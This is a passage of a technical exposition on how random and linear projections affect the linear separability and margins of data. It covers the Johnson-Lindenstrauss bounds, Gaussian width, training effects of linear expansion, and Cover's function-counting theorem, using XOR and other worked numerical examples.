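f(x₁, x₂) = (√(1 − ε)·x₁, √(1 − ε)·x₂, √(2ε)·x₁x₂)

The product x₁x₂ is 1 for both points of class A and −1 for both points of class B, so the third coordinate raises one class and lowers the other. Squared distances within a class go from 8 to 8(1 − ε), and squared distances between classes go from 4 to 4(1 − ε) + 8ε = 4(1 + ε). The distortion is exactly ε, and the plane where the third coordinate is zero separates the classes with margin √(2ε). The map is nonlinear because of the product.

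A map can nearly preserve every distance and still make inseparable classes separable, but only with a small margin, and the better it preserves distances, the smaller that margin must be. To give the XOR points a margin of 1, for example, a map must have a distortion of at least 0.5. Distance preservation therefore can't explain why a layer separates classes that no hyperplane could separate before.

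### Projecting the separator along with the data

If f is a random projection, the hull argument requires far more dimensions than necessary. For 10,000 points of length 1, half in each class, with a margin of 0.1, the largest distance is at most 2, so the distortion must be below 2 × 0.01/4 = 0.005. The formula from the lemma's proof then gives about 2.96 million dimensions. This bound is useless because 9,999 dimensions are enough to preserve every distance exactly.

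Arriaga and Vempala (2006) showed in *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning* that an algorithm can learn classes with a margin, which they call "robust" concepts, from a number of examples that does not depend on the number of attributes. They introduced a better argument, summarized by Blum, in which the separator's normal vector is projected along with the data.

Let w be the normal vector of the best hyperplane, scaled to length 1. Every point x of class A has ⟨w, x⟩ + b ≥ γ, and every point of class B has ⟨w, x⟩ + b ≤ −γ. After the projection, f(w) is the new normal vector and b stays the same. If f preserves the squared lengths of w + x and w − x to within a factor of 1 ± ε, then ⟨f(w), f(x)⟩ differs from ⟨w, x⟩ by at most ε. Every score ⟨w, x⟩ + b therefore changes by at most ε, and every point stays on its side if ε < γ. With ε = γ/2, every point keeps at least half of its margin.

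This condition is much weaker because it limits ε to the order of γ, while the hull argument limits it to the order of γ². Since m grows like 1/ε², the required m is of order γ⁻² log n for the separator argument and γ⁻⁴ log n for the hull argument. In the example, ε = 0.05 gives about 30,500 dimensions instead of 2.96 million. At this m, the matrix succeeds with probability at least 99.9 percent, because it has to preserve the lengths of about 20,000 vectors, two for each data point, instead of 50 million differences.

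For 10,000 points, 30,500 dimensions are still more than an exact embedding needs. But a million points with the same margin need about 45,700 dimensions by this argument, compared with 999,999 for an exact embedding and 4.4 million by the hull argument.

For data that don't have length 1, the relevant quantity is γ/R, where R is the largest length. Kakade's *Dimensionality Reduction and Learning* states the result in this form, with R²/γ² multiplying the logarithm. R can also be the largest distance from any chosen centre, because shifting all the points only shifts their images under a linear map, and shifts don't affect separability.

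Dropping the direction normal to a separating plane can make two classes linearly inseparable while barely changing the distances between points. Let class A consist of (a, 0, γ) and (−a, 0, γ), and class B of (0, a, −γ) and (0, −a, −γ), with a² = 1 − γ² so that all four points have length 1. A horizontal plane separates the classes with margin γ. Suppose a map drops the third coordinate and multiplies the other two by √(1 + γ²). Squared distances within a class grow by a factor of 1 + γ², and those between the classes shrink by a factor of 1 − γ². With γ = 0.1, no squared distance changes by more than 1 percent. But the four images are a rotated and rescaled copy of the XOR points, so no line can separate the classes.

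This linear map destroys the margin because it sends the normal vector (0, 0, 1) to zero, yet it barely changes the distances between the data points. Any guarantee based only on those distances must exclude this map, so it must require a distortion below γ², which is 0.01 here. The hull argument's limit is 0.005, half of that. A random matrix is very unlikely to shrink a particular direction this much if the direction does not depend on the matrix. McVay and colleagues avoid using the original normal vector because a given matrix may distort it very differently from the data. Their condition therefore applies to any matrix, random or not, but it has γ² where the separator argument has γ.

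### How a thin margin disappears when m is small

For each row g of a Gaussian matrix, the product ⟨g, w⟩⟨g, x⟩ is a noisy estimate of the score ⟨w, x⟩. If w and x have length 1, the estimate has mean ⟨w, x⟩ and standard deviation between 1 and √2. The score after projection is the mean of m such estimates, so its error is roughly 1/√m. At m = 100, the error is about as large as a margin of 0.1.

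Durrant and Kabán (2013), in *Sharp Generalization Error Bounds for Randomly-projected Classifiers*, worked out exactly how often this error moves a point to the wrong side. They consider a boundary through the origin whose normal vector makes an angle θ with x, where θ is less than 90 degrees. After a Gaussian projection to m dimensions, x is on the wrong side of the projected boundary with probability

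∫₀^θ sin^(m−1)φ dφ / ∫₀^π sin^(m−1)φ dφ

This probability does not depend on d, and it falls as m grows. For m = 1 it is θ/π. The table gives its values for a point of length 1 at distance 0.1 from the boundary, where cos θ = 0.1.

| Output dimension m | Chance that the point changes sides |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% |

In ten dimensions, the projected boundary classifies such a point little better than chance. In a thousand, it still misclassifies about 8 in 10,000 such points on average.

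Kabán and Durrant (2020), in *Structure from Randomness in Halfspace Learning with the Zero-One Loss*, bound the probability that a point changes sides by exp(−m cos²θ/2). Summing this bound over n points of length 1 with margin γ shows that all of them stay on the correct side with probability at least 1 − δ if m ≥ 2γ⁻² ln(n/δ). For 10,000 points, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this requires 2,764 dimensions. That is less than a tenth of the 30,500 dimensions, because only the sign of each score has to be right, not its size.

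A point on the wrong side of the projected boundary doesn't prove that the classes have become inseparable, since some other hyperplane may still divide them. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which random projection can leave no such hyperplane. Class A is (−1, 1) and (1, 1), class B is (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and a random projection takes the plane to a line. The horizontal axis divides the classes with margin 1. If the horizontal coordinates are multiplied by s, the margin in the plane is still 1, but the images are separable only if the random line is within an angle of arctan(1/s) of the vertical. The probability of this is 50 percent for s = 1, about 6 percent for s = 10 and 0.6 percent for s = 100.

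In this example, the margin relative to the length of the points is 1/√(1 + s²), which shrinks as s grows. Shi and colleagues prove a bound for this relative margin with explicit constants. In the running example of 10,000 points and γ = 0.1, it guarantees a positive margin with 99 percent probability once m exceeds about 28,400.

Even a projection to one dimension keeps a little information about the classes. Blum shows that if the data have relative margin γ, a hyperplane with a random normal vector has an error rate of at most 1/2 − γ/4 with probability of order γ. Finding a hyperplane that is slightly better than chance therefore takes about 1/γ random draws. Boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, can then build an accurate classifier from such hyperplanes.

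### Disjoint convex sets and Gaussian width

All of these values of m grow without limit as log n grows, even though a new point inside the convex hull of its own class doesn't affect whether the classes are separable. Bandeira, Mixon and Recht (2014), in *Compressive Classification and the Rare Eclipse Problem*, avoid this dependence on n by working with the hulls directly. They ask how small m can be if a random projection must keep two disjoint convex sets A and B disjoint with probability at least 1 − η. An "eclipse" is an overlap between the two projected sets.

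The images of A and B overlap exactly when the matrix sends a − b to zero for some a in A and b in B. The vectors that an m × d Gaussian matrix sends to zero form a random subspace of dimension d − m. Whether a − b lies in this subspace depends only on its direction, so let S be the set of unit vectors that point from a point of B to a point of A. The images are disjoint exactly when the subspace contains no vector in S.

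How easily a subspace can miss S depends on the size of S, which Bandeira and colleagues measure by its Gaussian width:

w(S) = average over g of the largest ⟨z, g⟩ with z in S

where g is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. If S is a single direction, the width is zero. If S contains every direction in a t-dimensional subspace, the width is about √t. For n separate directions, it is at most √(2 ln n). The squared width therefore works like a dimension, and it can be small even if S does not lie in any small subspace.

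A theorem of Gordon then implies that the sets stay disjoint with probability at least 1 − η if

m > (w(S) + √(2 ln(1/η)))² + 1

The running example fits this condition too. Each direction in S is a difference p − q between hull points, divided by its length, which is at least 2γ = 0.2. The inner product of g with p − q is at most the largest ⟨x, g⟩ over class A plus the largest −⟨x, g⟩ over class B. Each of these two maxima averages at most about √(2 ln 5,000) ≈ 4.13, so the width is at most 8.26/0.2 ≈ 41.3. With η = 0.01, this gives m ≈ 1,970.

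We now have four sufficient values of the dimension m for the same data (10,000 points of length 1 with a margin of 0.1), and m is smaller when the matrix has to preserve less.

| What the matrix has to preserve | Sufficient m |
|---|---|
| All distances between points, to within 0.5% of their squares | 2.96 million |
| The score of every point, to within half the margin | 30,500 |
| The sign of every score | 2,764 |
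| A gap of any size between the two hulls | about 1,970 |

Gaussian width also covers classes with infinitely many points. For two balls with radii r₁ and r₂ and centres c₁ and c₂, Bandeira and colleagues show that the squared width is

d·((r₁ + r₂)/|c₁ − c₂|)²

plus a bounded term. Doubling the distance between the centres therefore divides the required dimension by about four. In 10,000 dimensions, two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 20 apart have a squared width of about 100, and around 170 output dimensions keep them disjoint with 99 percent probability.

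Such a projection can't preserve the distances inside either ball, because it sends a subspace of more than 9,800 dimensions to zero and so maps many different points of the same ball to the same point. The classes still remain linearly separable. Preserving distances is therefore sufficient but not necessary for keeping a wide margin.

The condition on m is close to the best possible when the width is large. Bandeira and colleagues derive from a theorem of Amelunxen, Lotz, McCoy and Tropp that the projected sets overlap with probability at least 1 − η if m is below w(S)² − √(16d ln(4/η)). This bound is informative only if the squared width is well above √d, which it is not for the two balls above. In a simulation with d = 100, they drew 100 matrices for each combination of m and the angle of the cone that contains all the difference directions. A formula that is nearly d times the squared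 sine of that angle matches the values of m at which the projected sets go from overlapping to separate.

For ellipsoids, the required dimension depends on their shape. The width is at most

(F₁ + F₂)/(|c₁ − c₂| − h₁ − h₂) + 0.4

where Fᵢ is the square root of the sum of the squared half-axes of ellipsoid i, and hᵢ is how far it extends from its centre along the line between the centres. Long axes make F larger, but short ones hardly count. Suppose that in 10,000 dimensions each ellipsoid has 10 half-axes of length 1 and the rest of length 0.01, with centres 20 apart along a short axis. The bound on the width is then about 0.73, and 16 dimensions suffice with 99 percent probability. Bandeira and colleagues found that the bound is far too pessimistic when the ellipsoids are close together, and it gives nothing if they overlap along the line between their centres.

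If the ellipsoids don't overlap along that line, projecting the data onto it would separate the two classes in one dimension. But finding the line requires the centres, which someone who compresses the data before seeing any labels doesn't have. A single random matrix can also work for many classes at once. Bandeira and colleagues show that for k ellipsoids that are far enough apart, order log k dimensions are enough to keep every pair separate.

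### Classifiers trained after the projection

In practice, someone projects the data first and then trains a classifier on the result. The classes may also overlap slightly, so that no hyperplane divides them perfectly. Kabán and Durrant bound the error of this procedure without assuming that the classes are separable. They consider the linear classifier that makes the fewest errors on n projected training points, and they compare it with the best linear classifier h in the original space. With high probability, its error rate on new data is at most the sum of

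- the error rate of h,
- the average probability that the projection moves a point from the correct side of h to the wrong side, plus an allowance for an unlucky draw of the matrix,
- a term of order √(m/n) for the difficulty of choosing among hyperplanes in m dimensions from n examples.

Without the projection, the last term would be of order √(d/n), which is uninformative if the data have more dimensions than there are training points. Reducing m makes the last term smaller but makes points more likely to change sides, so the best m balances the two effects.

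Durrant and Kabán point out that Arriaga and Vempala's bounds get looser as the number of training examples grows, contrary to expectation and experience, because they preserve the geometry of every training point. In the newer bound, if the classes have relative margin γ, the terms for points that change sides stay below a tolerance t once m ≥ 8γ⁻² ln(1/(tδ)), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of points. Blum gives a result of the same form, in which a small fraction of the distribution may end up on the wrong side.

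The margin also does not have to be wide everywhere. The bound uses the average probability that a point changes sides, so a few points close to the boundary add little to it. Durrant and Kabán note that this average can be small even if the smallest margin is tiny.

Kabán and Durrant also give a condition under which no correctly classified point with a margin above some threshold changes sides. The required m grows with the squared Gaussian width of the set of those points' directions. The squared width is never much more than d, and it is much smaller for data with a simple structure. It is of order s if the data lie in an s-dimensional subspace, and of order s log(2d/s) if every point has only s nonzero coordinates. They use this to explain why drastic random compression works well for face recognition but less well for data sets with a lot of unstructured noise, which spreads the points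 over many directions.

Random projection can also be used only in a proof, to analyze classifiers that never project their data. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020) projects the data and the normal vectors together, then rounds each projected normal vector to a point on a fixed grid. Because the margin survives both steps, a wide-margin classifier behaves almost like one of a limited number of classifiers in a low-dimensional space, so a moderate number of examples is enough to estimate its error. Kabán and Durrant bound the error of an ordinary classifier in d dimensions by the sum of two terms. The first is the average, over its training points, of twice the probability that a projection to m dimensions would put the point on the wrong side, capped at 1 per point. The second is of order √(m/n).

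## Can a random linear map into more dimensions make classes separable?

No linear map can make inseparable classes separable, whatever its entries and however many output dimensions it has. The map that added the coordinate x₁x₂ was a near-isometry and gave the XOR points a small margin, but it was nonlinear. A linear map can't give them any margin, even if it distorts distances badly.

### Pulling a boundary back to the inputs

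Let M be any matrix with m rows and d columns, and suppose that some hyperplane separates the images Mx of the two classes. The hyperplane has a normal vector v with m entries and an offset τ, and the score ⟨v, Mx⟩ + τ is positive for every x in class A and negative for every x in class B. Written out, ⟨v, Mx⟩ is the sum of vᵢMᵢⱼxⱼ over all i and j. Adding up over i first turns this into ⟨Mᵀv, x⟩, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M, the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Therefore

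⟨v, Mx⟩ + τ = ⟨Mᵀv, x⟩ + τ

The right-hand side is the score of a hyperplane in the original d-dimensional space, with normal vector Mᵀv and the same offset. This score has the right sign for every data point, so the hyperplane separates the inputs. (Mᵀv can't be zero, because then every point would have the same score τ.) Therefore, if no hyperplane can separate the classes before the map, none can after it.

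The proof works for every m and every matrix M, random or not. It also covers a layer that adds a vector of offsets c to Mx, because this adds the same constant ⟨v, c⟩ to every score. Stacking linear layers doesn't help either, because the product of their matrices is a single matrix.

The equation implies that every linear readout on the expanded data labels the points exactly as some linear classifier on the original data does. So even when the classes overlap, a linear readout on the expanded data cannot make fewer mistakes than the best linear classifier on the original data. The same is true with more than two classes, because each class's linear score on the expanded data equals a linear score on the original data. If a linear up-projection followed by a linear readout improves accuracy in an experiment, the gain must come from training reaching a different boundary among those already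 available.

The hull criterion leads to the same conclusion. A linear map takes a weighted average of points to the same weighted average of their images, so a point in both hulls has an image in both new hulls. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for classes that fill whole subspaces. A matrix maps a subspace onto a subspace, and every subspace contains the origin, so two such classes still meet there. The paper's example in the plane uses two lines through the origin, one through (1, 1) and the other through (−1, 1), which together contain the four XOR points.

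Suppose a random matrix with 10,000 rows maps the XOR points into 10,000 dimensions. A row (g₁, g₂) sends the points of class A to g₁ + g₂ and −(g₁ + g₂), and those of class B to g₁ − g₂ and −(g₁ − g₂). The two points of a class have opposite values in every coordinate, so the midpoint of each class is still the origin and the hulls still cross there. The images also lie in a plane inside the 10,000-dimensional space, because each is a linear combination of the matrix's two columns.

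The linear map whose matrix has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) keeps x₁ and x₂ and adds their sum as a third coordinate. The sum is 2 and −2 for the two points of class A and 0 for both points of class B, so no threshold on it separates the classes. The product x₁x₂ would separate them, as it did in the previous section's nonlinear map, but no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ equals it at all four points.

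### Separable classes stay separable

With probability 1, a Gaussian matrix M with m rows and d columns, where m ≥ d, also doesn't destroy separability. Its first column is nonzero with probability 1. Each later column is independent of the ones before it, which span a subspace of fewer than m dimensions because m ≥ d. A Gaussian vector falls into any given subspace of lower dimension with probability zero, so no column is a combination of the earlier ones, and Mx = 0 only if x = 0. The map is then one-to-one, since two points with the same image would differ by a vector that M sends to zero.

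A one-to-one matrix has a left inverse, a matrix N for which NMx = x for every x. If a hyperplane with normal w and offset b separates the inputs, then

⟨w, x⟩ + b = ⟨w, NMx⟩ + b = ⟨Nᵀw, Mx⟩ + b

and the hyperplane with normal Nᵀw separates the images. For example, the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 divides (1, 1) from the other three XOR points. Under the three-row matrix above, it becomes the plane on which the third coordinate equals 1. A Gaussian matrix with two or more rows also preserves this division with probability 1.

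Together, the two arguments show that for m ≥ d, a Gaussian matrix with probability 1 doesn't change whether the classes are linearly separable. This holds for any number of points, including infinitely many, so it doesn't need a union bound or a condition on log n. If m is smaller than d, only the first argument applies, so a random projection still can't make inseparable classes separable, but it can destroy separability, as the thin margins of the previous section showed.

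A one-to-one matrix may still shrink the margin severely. When m = d, a Gaussian matrix scaled by 1/√m can shrink some directions to roughly 1/d of their length, nearly a thousandfold reduction for d = 784. A margin in such a direction would still be positive but hard to find in practice. Making m larger than d protects against this.

### The lemma when m exceeds d

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is nontrivial only when m is smaller than d. If m is at least d, copying the d input coordinates and filling the remaining m − d with zeros preserves every distance between points in the space exactly, without any randomness. Larsen and Nelson therefore include d in their upper bound on the necessary dimension and call that term "obvious (the identity map)".

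For common image data, the lemma's bound is often larger than d. For 10,000 points and ε = 0.1, it requires 7,895 dimensions, but an image has only 784 pixel values in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 3,072 in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

One of the data sets in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss bound for embedding with random projections*, an example from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, has 300 images of digits with only 64 pixels each. For 300 points and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4,889 dimensions. According to the example, using random projections on these images "does not make sense", because it doesn't reduce the dimension.

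The calculation behind the lemma also holds for a wide random matrix, because it doesn't depend on the original dimension d. If a Gaussian matrix maps 10,000 images from 784 dimensions to 10,000, the formula implies that the squared distances between them probably change by less than about 9 percent. Padding the images with zeros wouldn't change the distances at all. The bound can reassure a designer who wants a wide random matrix for another reason, but it isn't a reason to use one.

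### What a wide Gaussian matrix does to the input space

When m is well above d, a Gaussian matrix nearly preserves the length of every vector in the input space, whereas the lemma covers only the differences between n chosen points. Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, uses the guiding heuristic that tall random matrices (those with many more rows than columns) should act as approximate isometries.

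Singular values make this precise. Any matrix M with m ≥ d rotates or reflects the input space, stretches it along d perpendicular axes, and places the result in a d-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional space. The d stretch factors are the singular values of M. If s_min is the smallest and s_max the largest, then every vector x satisfies

s_min|x| ≤ |Mx| ≤ s_max|x|

For an m × d Gaussian matrix, a theorem of Gordon puts the average smallest singular value at no less than √m − √d and the average largest at no more than √m + √d. After the division by √m, the average stretch factors therefore lie between

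1 − √(d/m) and 1 + √(d/m)

For MNIST images and m = 10,000, √(784/10,000) = 0.28, so the matrix shrinks or stretches lengths by at most about 28 percent. For points in the plane, such as the XOR points, the limit is √(2/10,000), or about 1.4 percent. These are averages over draws of the matrix. Vershynin's deviation bound implies that, with at least 99 percent probability, a single draw adds no more than 3.3 percentage points in either case. For CIFAR images, the limit at the same m is 55 percent, so the map is not close to an isometry.

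The stretch shrinks slowly as the layer widens. For MNIST images, m would have to be 78,400, a hundred times the input dimension, to bring the stretch down to 10 percent.

Vershynin's proof for a broader class of matrices shows why m does not need to depend on the number of data points. It follows the proof of the lemma but replaces the directions between data points with a finite net of directions, chosen so that every direction in the space is within distance 1/4 of one in the net. A net of at most 9^d directions is enough. If the matrix nearly preserves squared length along each direction in the net, the error along any other direction is at most twice the largest error in the net. A union bound over the net then requires m to grow with the logarithm of 9^d, which is proportional to d. For 784 dimensions, the net may contain up to about 10^748 directions, so the proof amounts to applying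 the lemma to that many vectors.

The lemma gives a tighter bound for a fixed, finite data set. With m = 10,000 and 10,000 MNIST images, it limits the change in squared distance to about 9 percent, and in distance to about 4.5 percent. The 28 percent figure is for the worst direction in the whole space, and the difference between two given images is unlikely to point that way.

The stretch factors also limit the margin. If p and q are points of the two hulls, their images are M(p − q) apart, so the distance between the new hulls is at least s_min and at most s_max times the old distance. The new margin γ′ satisfies

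s_min γ ≤ γ′ ≤ s_max γ

For MNIST images at m = 10,000, a margin can therefore grow or shrink by at most about 28 percent, and a margin of zero stays zero. Making the layer wider narrows this range, so the margin approaches its original value. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes the limiting case, where the number of columns is fixed and the number of rows grows. There, a Gaussian matrix behaves like a scaled orthogonal matrix, which changes the size of the data but not their shape.

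A wide random linear layer places a nearly undistorted copy of the data in a d-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional output space. The data don't extend into the other m − d dimensions. Any hyperplane in the output space that isn't parallel to this subspace intersects it in a (d − 1)-dimensional hyperplane, so the expansion adds no new linear boundaries between classes.

### What linear expansion can change

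Linear expansion doesn't change which boundaries a linear classifier can draw, but it can affect which one training finds and how quickly, and what a later nonlinear layer can do.

The path of gradient descent (the standard training method, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the slope of the loss) depends on how a network represents its function. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, isolate this effect with linear networks, whose extra layers add no expressive power. In their simplest example, they replace a linear model's weight vector w by the product of a vector w₁ and a single number w₂, and train both. If h is the step size and ∇ the gradient of the loss at w, one step changes the product w = w₁w₂ to approximately

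w − h·w₂²·∇ − (h/w₂)·⟨w₁, ∇⟩·w

Ordinary gradient descent would give w − h∇. The factor w₂² makes the step size adapt during training. The last term moves w along its current direction. If the weights started near zero, that direction is a combination of past gradients, so the term works like momentum. In ordinary regression with the pth power of the error as the loss, this can speed up training considerably when p > 2. In some of Arora and colleagues' experiments, it was faster than AdaGrad and AdaDelta, two methods designed to adapt step sizes. They also prove that no penalty added to the loss can reproduce the effect.

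*Collapsible Linear Blocks for Super-Efficient Super Resolution* (2021) applies the same update to ExpandNets, networks that replace a single weight with a product of trained factors. The factors affect training, and afterwards the network can use their product as a single weight.

Using these results to argue for width requires care. Arora and colleagues found that wide and narrow linear layers accelerate training equally, so only the number of layers matters, and they found no acceleration for the usual squared error (p = 2). They also assume small steps and small starting weights. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, do find a benefit from width. They note that expanding a hidden layer of a linear network with a matrix and contracting it again with the matrix's left inverse changes the weights but not the function.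 For networks with nonlinear units, they prove that splitting a unit into several copies rescales the curvature of the loss. They also prove that some of the resulting weights are better conditioned, meaning that the curvature differs less between directions, which makes gradient descent faster. In their experiments, wider networks had smaller condition numbers and converged faster. The two results don't conflict, because Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues study which minima exist and how likely a random start is to lie near one, whereas Arora and colleagues follow the path of training from a particular kind of start.

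Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, derive exact solutions for the training of two-layer linear networks under certain assumptions, including uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Depending on the relative size of the weights in the two layers, the hidden representation either hardly changes (the lazy regime) or reorganizes around the task (the rich regime). Networks in both regimes can compute the same functions.

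All four of these works let training change the matrices. With a frozen random M, the effect is much smaller. If the readout has weights v, the boundary in the input space has the normal u = Mᵀv, and a gradient step on v changes u to

u − h·MᵀM∇

where ∇ is now the gradient of the loss with respect to u. The only difference from training on the inputs is the fixed matrix MᵀM. Its eigenvalues are the squared stretch factors, so for MNIST images at m = 10,000 they lie between about 0.52 and 1.64. Training moves up to three times as fast in some directions as in others, and since nobody chose those directions with the data in mind, this may help or hurt. As m grows, MᵀM approaches the identity matrix and the difference disappears.

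If a single weight vector u on the original inputs minimizes the loss, training ends at the same boundary with or without the linear expansion. For example, logistic regression is a common way to train a linear classifier. By symmetry, its best solution on the XOR points gives all four a score of exactly zero, both in the plane and after a linear expansion to 10,000 dimensions.

A penalty on the readout can make the final boundary different. Designers often add a multiple of |v|² to the loss to keep the weights small. When m exceeds d, many readouts v produce the same normal u in the input space, and the penalty favours the shortest. Its squared length is

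⟨u, (MᵀM)⁻¹u⟩

instead of |u|². Boundaries whose normals lie in directions that M stretches become cheaper, and those in directions that M shrinks become dearer. By Vershynin's bounds, the new penalty on MNIST images at m = 10,000 is between about 0.61 and 1.93 times the old one. A support vector machine, which minimizes this length, may therefore choose a slightly different separating hyperplane after the expansion, and its accuracy on new data may differ too.

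The scale of the matrix matters more. Without the division by √m, MᵀM is close to m times the identity, and the same penalty is about m times weaker. Widening an unscaled linear layer from 1,000 to 10,000 outputs without adjusting the penalty weakens the regularization about tenfold. This can raise or lower test accuracy, and an experimenter could mistake a gain for a benefit of the added dimensions.

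Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of all squared weights, can favour low-rank maps when the linear layers are trained. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2023), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers*, study this in networks with several linear layers before a single ReLU layer. The added layers don't enlarge the set of functions that the network can compute. With two linear layers, however, weight decay on both in effect penalizes the sum of the singular values of their product, and with more layers it penalizes a sum of smaller powers of them. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has the same sum of squares as one with singular values √2 and 0, but the plain sums are 2 and about 1.41, so the penalty favours the second matrix, which responds to only one direction of the input. In Parkinson and colleagues' experiments, this improved predictions on new data when the true output depended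 on only a few directions. A frozen random matrix doesn't produce this bias toward low rank, because the penalty on its readout is nearly the same in all directions once m is much larger than d.

The most important use of a linear expansion is to prepare inputs for a nonlinear function. A function applied separately to each coordinate can do little with the raw inputs. For example, squaring each coordinate sends all four XOR points, (±1, ±1), to (1, 1). Xu and colleagues prove that if a random Gaussian matrix is applied first and maps into enough dimensions, squaring its outputs makes two subspaces that meet only at the origin linearly separable with high probability. The matrix alone cannot separate the subspaces, but it supplies many different directions, and squaring turns each into a new feature.

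The expansion must come directly before the nonlinear function to have this effect. If another matrix W comes between them, the network computes σ(WMx), and the number of nonlinear units is the number of rows of W, however many dimensions M maps into. A network that uses the single matrix WM computes the same function. A residual network is an exception, because each of its layers adds its output to a running vector of fixed length. Expanding the input makes that vector longer and leaves coordinates free. A later layer could then add a nonlinear function such as x₁x₂ to one of these without changing x₁ and x₂.

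## Does Cover's theorem say that more dimensions make separation likelier?

According to Cover's theorem, more dimensions make separation likelier if the labels are random and the points are in general position, a condition that rules out certain alignments among them. A linear map from d dimensions into a larger space can't put more than d points in general position there, so the theorem gives no reason to expect such a map to make separation likelier.

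Thomas Cover published the theorem in 1965, in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition*. His report for the US Air Force a year earlier, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), already contains the formula and most of its consequences. Cover credits several earlier authors with proofs and traces their method to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, who counted the regions into which hyperplanes cut a space.

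### Counting the labellings

There are 2ⁿ ways to give each of n points in d dimensions one of two labels. Cover counts how many of these labellings a hyperplane through the origin can separate. He assumes the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). In the plane, this rules out two points on the same line through the origin. In three dimensions, it also rules out three points on the same plane through the origin. Points drawn from a Gaussian distribution are in general position with probability 1.

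Let C(a, k) be the number of ways to choose k items from a. The number of separable labellings is then

L(n, d) = 2 Σ C(n−1, k), with k running from 0 to d − 1

The number of separable labellings depends only on n and d, so it is the same for any n points in general position. For three points in the plane, it is 2(1 + 2) = 6 out of 8.

The proof, which Orhan (2014) sets out in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of n points and add a new point z. Any hyperplane that separates the old points puts z on one side, so at least one label for z works. Both labels work exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through z. We can tilt such a hyperplane slightly to put z on either side without crossing any other point. Conversely, if one separating hyperplane puts z on the positive side and another puts it on the negative side, we can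 move gradually from the first to the second by taking weighted averages of their normal vectors. Every hyperplane along the way still separates the old points, and one of them passes through z.

So L(n + 1, d) equals L(n, d) plus the number of labellings that a hyperplane through z can separate. The normal vector of such a hyperplane is perpendicular to z, so the scores depend only on the projections of the points onto the (d − 1)-dimensional space perpendicular to z. The projections are in general position there, which gives

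L(n + 1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d − 1)

A single nonzero point can have either label, so L(1, d) = 2 for all d ≥ 1, and L(n, 0) = 0. The recursion adds neighbouring entries as Pascal's triangle does, which is why the formula contains binomial coefficients.

### The threshold at n = 2d

If n is at most d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so all 2ⁿ labellings are separable. For larger n, the chance that a hyperplane can separate a labelling picked at random is L(n, d)/2ⁿ, which equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

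At n = 2d there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than d times. Heads and tails are equally likely to be the one that does, so exactly half of all labellings are separable.

Cover also considered adding random points with random labels until no hyperplane can separate them. The number of points added before separation fails has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get d heads, so its average is 2d. He proposed 2d as the natural capacity of a linear classifier, or two points for each adjustable weight.

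The change from nearly all labellings to almost none becomes sharper as d grows:

| Dimension d | Separable at n = 1.8d | At n = 2d | At n = 2.2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9999% | 50% | 0.001% |

For a fixed number of points, the chance of separation rises with d, and quickly once d passes n/2. In this sense, data separate more easily in high dimension. The comparison is between one set of points in general position in a low-dimensional space and another set in general position in a higher-dimensional space, and it doesn't involve a map from the first space to the second.

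### Four points and a hundred points in the plane

Most classifiers allow an offset b, so their hyperplanes need not pass through the origin. Appending a 1 to every point turns the score ⟨w, x⟩ + b into the inner product of (w, b) with (x, 1), which gives a hyperplane through the origin of a space with one more dimension. The number of separable labellings with offsets is therefore L(n, d + 1), as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) also notes. General position now means that no d + 1 of the points lie on a common hyperplane, so in the plane no three may lie on a line.

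For four such points in the plane, the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. With the XOR points, a line can separate the two labellings that put all points in one class, the eight that single out one point, and the four that divide the square into neighbouring pairs. It cannot separate XOR or the same labelling with the classes swapped. Moving the points can change which two labellings are inseparable, but there are always two. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the inseparable labellings are those that put the inner point in one class and the other three in the other.

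A hundred points in the plane have 2(1 + 99 + 4,851) = 9,902 labellings that a line can separate. That is about 8 in every 10²⁷ of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.27 × 10³⁰) possible labellings. In 49 dimensions, half of all labellings of a hundred points are separable by a hyperplane, and in 99 dimensions all of them are.

### Why linear expansion doesn't change the count

If a Gaussian matrix maps the hundred points from the plane into 10,000 dimensions, the number of separable labellings is still 9,902, because a hyperplane in the larger space divides the images just as some line divides the original points. Putting 10,000 into the formula as the dimension would wrongly give all 2¹⁰⁰ labellings.

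The formula fails here because the images are not in general position in the larger space. General position would require all hundred to be linearly independent, but they lie in a plane through the origin, where any three vectors are dependent. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) prove the corresponding result for any map in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*. If the images span r dimensions and every r of them are independent, a hyperplane through the origin can separate exactly L(n, r) labellings, however many dimensions the output space has. This is because the part of the readout's normal vector perpendicular to the span adds zero to every score. In our example, appending a 1 for the offset makes r equal to 3.

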